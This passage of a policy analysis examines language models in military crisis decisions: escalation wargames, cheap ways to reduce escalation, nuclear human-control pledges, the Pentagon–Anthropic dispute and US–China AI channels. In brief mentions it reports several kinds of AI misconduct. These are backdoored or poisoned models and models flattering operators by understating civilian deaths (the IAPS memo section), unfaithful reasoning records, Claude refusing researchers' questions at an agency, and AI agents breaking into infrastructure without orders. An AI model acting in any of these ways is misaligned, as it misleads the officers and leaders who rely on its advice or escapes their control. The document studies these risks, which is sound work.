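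Consistency and aggression are separate traits in these models. GLM and DeepSeek recommended nuclear options most often and were also the least consistent. But Google's Gemini was the most consistent, with all five answers agreeing on 72 percent of questions, and it recommended actual nuclear use more often than any other model. It also chose no escalation more often than any other. A staff that got the same answer from Gemini five times would know what it recommends, but the answer could still be wrong. War on the Rocks compares this to a butcher weighing a steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong result.

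The fixed options also excluded some answers the models would have given. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 percent of the crisis answers. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time suggesting conditional cooperation, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing did not allow. A fixed list of options may therefore make a model look more rigid than it is. Officers who ask a model to rank options they have already written could miss similar compromises.

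### Two cheap ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature, because users can control the models' tendency to escalate. They repeated Rivera's simulation from the neutral start with one small model, Mistral 7B, and made two changes that a staff officer with no technical training could make. They ran each version ten times.

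Elbaum and Panter made two changes to the original simulation. First, they lowered the temperature. As an invented example, suppose that each action is a single word and that a model at a temperature of 1 chooses "hold" 60 percent of the time, "probe" 30 percent and "strike" 10 percent. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results, which gives about 78, 20 and 2 percent. Near zero, the model almost always chooses "hold". Second, they changed the instructions. The original simulation asked the model to write private thoughts before acting. Elbaum and Panter asked it to write about how to balance its goals against the risk of provoking adversaries or, in another version, about strategies for de-escalation.

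| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instructions to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instructions to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 percent. None of the ten runs with the de-escalation instructions included nuclear actions, which had already been rare without them. Scores still rose over the 14 days in every version, but they ended about 40 percent lower with either the near-zero temperature or the de-escalation instructions than with neither.

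These small changes have large effects, which supports the view that escalation is not a fixed trait of the models. But the results are less reassuring than Elbaum and Panter suggest. Lowering the temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, so it helps only when that answer is restrained. If "strike" had the 60 percent in the example, a near-zero temperature would make the model choose it almost every time. And if one sentence about de-escalation can halve a score, a sentence about showing resolve could presumably raise it. The officer who writes the instructions therefore has a lot of influence over the advice, and the leader who reads it may never see those instructions.

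Elbaum and Panter chose a small model with little safety training because they expected it to escalate more, which would make the test harder. But its untreated score of 6.37 was below the averages that Rivera and colleagues found for GPT-4 (about 10) and GPT-3.5 (about 21), so the test may have been easy. The simulation also did not measure whether countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A government wants software that avoids needless escalation without advising surrender, and an escalation score alone is not enough to judge whether a model does this.

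### A model as an analyst

Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and the nuclear benchmark's designers oppose the idea. The results are therefore mostly relevant to what a model might write in a summary, a forecast or a list of options. A model that assists an analyst is not scored on territory and cannot launch weapons, so Payne's rates of nuclear use do not apply to it. Some of the other findings probably do apply, especially since officers who see escalatory advice seem to make more escalatory choices.

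Payne's models forecast the opponent's action on every turn, which is the closest these studies come to intelligence work. On average, Claude's forecasts were 85 points away from what the opponent did, GPT-5.2's 97 and Gemini's 149. Claude came within 50 points in 66 percent of cases. This measure is hard to interpret because 50 points is enough to separate diplomatic pressure from a border incursion, while the steps from limited nuclear use up to the final nuclear warning are 100 to 150 points apart. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression, and in 11 percent of cases the opponent's action was at least 200 points more severe than it had forecast. Gemini tended to overestimate aggression.

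These averages conceal the errors that would matter most to a leader. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down and forecast far less escalation than followed. In one of them, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. A forecast based on a rival's past behaviour will be right in most weeks, but it is most likely to fail when the rival's situation has changed, which is when Blue needs it. Payne had no human forecasters in the same games, so his results do not show whether a person would have done better.

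If Blue's staff asks a model once what Red intends, they get one of several answers it could have given, with no indication of how much those answers vary. Asking several times, with the facts in a different order, would reveal much of that variation with little extra effort. If four answers call the ships an exercise and one calls them an invasion force, the report to the head of government should include that disagreement. The split does not mean there is an 80 percent chance of an exercise, because all five answers come from the same model and share its faults, much as two reports from one sensor do.

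Staff can look for some of those faults by changing the question. They could swap the countries' names and see whether the same troop movements look more threatening when Red makes them. They could ask once with the goal of holding the island and once with the goal of avoiding war, since League and Dawson's games suggest the goal can change the answer. They could also ask for innocent explanations, including an accident, because Payne's models rarely offered one. Using a second company's model might help, though models trained on similar public text could share a slant.

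Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system with the instructions, documents and tools its users will have, because it may behave differently from the general model underneath. Researchers could test a model for early warning by giving it a large set of invented intelligence files, some about states preparing to attack and others about states holding exercises or suffering technical faults. They could then count its missed attacks and false alarms and compare them with those of human analysts who read the same files. The files would have to be new, because a model may draw on known history. League and Dawson report that in a set of Napoleonic wargames their AI players had France invade Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game. A model given the warning data of November 1979 might likewise identify the false alarm from the date.

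## Rules and procedures, and the evidence for them

Military staffs can test a model to learn how far to trust it, but they also need rules for who runs the tests, who may use the model and what officers do when it raises an alarm. Governments have said little publicly about such rules. Their firmest promises concern the final order to launch a nuclear weapon.

### Human control of nuclear use

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have promised, in varying words, to leave any decision on nuclear use to people. The other two are Israel and North Korea. India repeated its position at the UN in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

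Some of the main texts cover more of the process than others. SIPRI cites the first three below as evidence of what the nuclear-armed states intend.

| Text | States behind it | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| Blueprint for Action from a summit in Seoul, September 2024 | About 60, without China or Russia | The same |
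| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 votes in favour | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |

The Lima statement matters because the two rivals made it together, but it covers only the decision. If software detects a launch, estimates the chance that it is an attack and ranks the possible responses, and the president orders a strike after reading one page, the statement is satisfied because a human made the decision. The 2022 wording is broader because it also covers the information behind the decision, but it calls only for human control and involvement. An officer who forwards a model's summary without checking it would count as involved.

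These promises address the danger that a machine might launch weapons on its own. No major government is known to want this, so most of them give up little by keeping the promise. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would give up more. North Korea may be such a state, and it has made no promise.

No evidence shows that these promises have changed any government's behavior, and none of the texts includes a way to check compliance. Cold War false alarms offer some indirect support for human control because people rejected the warnings. But they did so with the help of other sensors, or because they knew the equipment was unreliable. A president who sees only a page produced by the software would have no other sensor data and wouldn't know whether the software was reliable.

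UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), comes closer to covering the analysis that precedes a decision, because it calls for human control and oversight of the whole command system, including any AI in it. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons, and four of those six (the United States, Russia, Britain and France) are among the seven states that have promised human control. No nuclear weapon state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

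These votes show that support is strongest among states with no nuclear command systems to control. They do not show that the four governments plan to break their promises. A government may prefer a promise it worded itself to a demand written by others, and the resolution is not legally binding. In December 2026, 75 states at a review conference for the treaty banning nuclear weapons again called for human control, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

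### Rules for decision-support software

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover analysis software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to an assumption that such software preserves human judgement because it only shapes decisions. Their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommends extending the directive to cover it. A named person would be accountable for each engagement that relied on AI recommendations, and operators would carefully review every suggested target at every stage. The Pentagon would keep readable records of the system's reasoning and have lawyers review the software as they review weapons.

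The memo covers both errors that a rushed officer might miss and faults that ordinary testing might miss. An enemy could corrupt the training data, or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a certain condition triggers the fault. A model could also learn to tell its operators what they want to hear, for example by understating likely civilian deaths. Researchers have observed these faults in experiments, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways think they could plausibly occur in operations.

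Careful review of each target would have been possible even at the pace of the Iran war. Spending 20 minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or 28 people each working a 12-hour shift. Repeating the review at four stages would take about 110 people. A large headquarters could find them, but it would lose much of the staff saving that makes the software attractive.

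These rules would help less in the island crisis. The page Blue's head of government reads on whether Red is about to invade recommends no target, so the accountability rule would not require anyone to review it or answer for it. Records of the system's reasoning would be more useful, but only if they were accurate. A language model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, which is why the memo calls for "faithful" records. Checking that a record is faithful remains an open research problem.

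NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 applies to the whole alliance and is not limited to weapons. According to Dennis Phua's commentary for RSIS, it emphasises accountability, explainability, reliability, traceability, governability and risk management. Phua thinks such principles are worthwhile but don't address part of the problem. Even a reliable system with responsible operators can correctly warn that ships are gathering, and leaders may feel they have to respond visibly before anyone knows why the ships are there.

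CSET advises commanders to decide when, where and in what circumstances their staff may use a system, and to be ready to change its settings as conditions change. In Blue's case, someone would have to reconsider the image model's threshold when the crisis began instead of leaving it where an engineer set it months earlier. Commanders should also ask whether the training data match the present situation. A model trained on five years of peacetime traffic may do badly once fishing boats stay in port and warships switch off their transponders.

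CSET also recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification for units, and an officer in each unit who records AI errors as safety officers record accidents. It is unclear how many units do any of this, and no published trial compares units that follow the advice with units that don't. The evidence that training reduces automation bias is also weak, because the cadets who showed less bias than the public differed from it in many ways besides training.

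The case for recording errors is stronger. After the false alarms of 1980, investigators traced the fault and NORAD changed its equipment. No comparable public record exists for chatbots in intelligence work. If the US military logged cases like the false report about the Chinese ship, it could at least learn how often such errors occur.

### Limits set by a company

Companies can also restrict how armed forces use their models. The main test so far is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of the Maven Smart System. The dispute began when the Pentagon sought access to Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026) reports that the company wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, for which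 it considered current models too unreliable, and for mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Hegseth used two laws to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude its products from military contracts. In August a judge in California called the designation under one law "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

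The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The appeals court found this concern reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved such refusals. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling would discourage companies from adopting safeguards. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), published in Lawfare, described a rehearing as likely.

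Each side has a reasonable general argument. A commander can't base plans on a tool that might stop working because its maker dislikes the operation, and voters can remove a government but not a company. But the developer may know more than the buyer about where its model fails, and a government that punishes companies for setting limits may hear less about those failures.

But the dispute has little to do with misjudgement in a crisis. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both exceptions, analysts could still have used a chatbot to summarise intelligence, interpret a rival's intentions or propose courses of action. One company's limits also work only if the customer can't go elsewhere. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

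### Agreements between states

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Almost 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states agree to test their systems, to train staff to recognise automation bias and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The November revision dropped the February version's call for human control over nuclear decisions.

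The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar voluntary principles, but the great powers have gradually stopped endorsing them. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the blueprint but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

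Countries' positions have also diverged at the United Nations. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes resolution 80/23 as the General Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command. Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue them. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from countries such as the United States and Russia had weakened the agreed text, which left open whether any future rules would be binding. States that reject binding rules for weapons seem unlikely to accept them for analysis software, which is harder to see and easier to change.

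No one has measured whether countries that endorsed these texts test their software more thoroughly than countries that did not. The texts do not require states to report what they have done, so outsiders can't tell. They may still be useful, for example by giving an officer who wants more testing something to cite.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi also agreed in Washington to set up a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the channel was still under construction and would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

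The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, with Xi calling for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the channel was working.

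Bessent's version would apply to more than nuclear weapons, but it would do little to prevent misjudgement. Humans read the false report and passed it on, and the Americans who prepared to board the Chinese ship were also human, so their mistake would not have violated the agreement.

A channel could have helped in that case if someone had used it to ask about the cargo before boarding. It is unclear whether the planned channel is meant for such questions. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will sit at each end. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on AI agents that break into the other country's infrastructure without orders. He writes that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. Payne's simulated leaders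 had the same difficulty, since they had no way to prove that an accident was not deliberate.

Defence officials are working on a separate channel. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a new US-China working group on crisis communication met for the first time on 2 and 3 November. Beijing suspended its hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but made little use of it. A channel that one side closes in protest may be unavailable in the crisis it was built for. The warning room that American and Russian officers shared around New Year 2000 stayed open during a tense period, but only for a few weeks.

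### Before anyone acts on a warning

A government can adopt some safeguards without a rival's agreement. Phua proposes four questions for it to ask before acting on an AI-supported warning. Can others see the response? Can the government reverse it if the assessment changes? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it reduce future options before the government is confident about what the warning means? In the island crisis, the answers might be as follows.

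| Blue's possible step | Visible to Red | Reversible | Creates commitments | Reduces options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask another agency to recheck the images | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fuel ships in harbour | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Fly more patrols near Red's port | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps, if Red responds |
| Land a brigade on the island | Yes | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Announce that an invasion is coming | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

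Blue could take the first two steps on a weak warning and save the last two for a strong one. This works even if the software is often wrong, because Blue then loses only some fuel and a few hours of analysts' time to a false alarm. Armed forces could write the distinction into their procedures, so that an alert does not automatically set off steps that the other side can see. In June 1980, an alert automatically set off such a step when an airborne command post took off in the Pacific, although NORAD had already rejected the warning.

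No one has tested the four questions in a game or experiment. The CSIS games suggest that asking them may not be enough, since players ordered extra surveillance even though they knew how it might look to the rival.

The questions also conflict with Fearon's theory, which favours costly steps such as landing a brigade when Red doubts Blue's resolve. If Red is planning to invade because it thinks Blue will not fight, the steps that look safest in the table would not correct that mistake.

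Delay can be dangerous too, as Phua accepts. Suppose that one more day would show whether Red is exercising or invading. If Red is only exercising, reinforcing the island now has a 10 percent chance of provoking a war, which Blue values at −100. If Red is invading, waiting a day raises Blue's chance of losing the island, which it values at −50, by 20 percentage points. Either mistake gives Blue an expected loss of 10, so Blue should wait unless it thinks an invasion is more likely than not. If waiting instead raised the chance of losing the island by 80 points, Blue should reinforce now if it thinks the chance of invasion is above 20 percent. Governments can prepare by making delay less dangerous, for example by stationing supplies on the island in calm times.

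Independent confirmation of warnings is the best-supported safeguard here. American officers dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes because other sensors had detected nothing. But requiring two sensors to agree can also mean missing real attacks, 10 more in every 1,000 in the theory section's example.

Confirmation is harder when the rival can attack the sensors. If Red blinds one of Blue's two sensors, Blue has to decide how to count the missing one. If Blue treats the loss as confirmation of an attack, Red could set off a nuclear alarm by blinding a satellite for purely conventional reasons. If Blue treats it as a lack of confirmation, Red could suppress a true warning. A third type of sensor would reduce the problem. So would submarines that could retaliate later, because Blue would have less need to decide at once.

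Confirmation also depends on knowing where each report came from. A report that listed the origin and date of each claim, and which claims a program had inferred from other claims, would have made it easier to notice the errors behind the Minab strike and the false report about the Chinese ship. Palantir later added a partial version of this check to Maven.

Intelligence agencies will resist full records because they protect their sources, sometimes even from their own armed forces. An agency could instead give each source a code, so that a reader could see that three reports rest on the same intercept without learning whose telephone it was. Every summary would have to keep the codes, but a language model that condenses hundreds of reports into a page could easily drop them unless the software adds them separately.

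### Rivals who do not reciprocate

Critics can object that a careful state is at a disadvantage against a careless one. This objection is most convincing for limits that slow a state's attack or defense. If Red knows that Blue always waits ten minutes for a second sensor, Red may be more tempted to attack by surprise. But the delay helps Red only if Red could destroy Blue's ability to retaliate in that time. A state with secure submarines can therefore be more cautious than one whose missiles sit in known locations.

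Other safeguards help without the rival adopting them. Blue benefits from knowing when two reports share a source, even if Red doesn't track its own sources. This also makes Red safer, because Blue is less likely to attack it by mistake. In Schelling's model, a rival with less reason to fear a mistaken attack can demand more evidence before it strikes, so one side's improvement can make both safer without an agreement.

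Verification is a bigger obstacle for promises between states. Under START, the Americans and Soviets could put launchers in the open for satellites to photograph, but states can't display software in the same way. Even if a state let a rival's inspectors examine its warning software, it could replace that software the next day. The Pentagon had a similar concern about its own supplier. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, part of its case against Anthropic was that the company could, in theory, change Claude's behaviour through updates. Governments are likely to be at least as suspicious of a rival's software.

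States can observe some of what the software leads people to do. Blue can see whether Red's bombers start their engines after each ambiguous radar track, even though it can't see the threshold in Red's warning system. Governments could also invite each other's officers to exercises and let them watch how a crew handles a false alarm. Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would reveal less about secret systems than an inspection would. Each government could then check its own models against the other's list of known failures. Even a government that completely distrusted the other would have a reason to do this, because a false alarm in its own warning system endangers it too.
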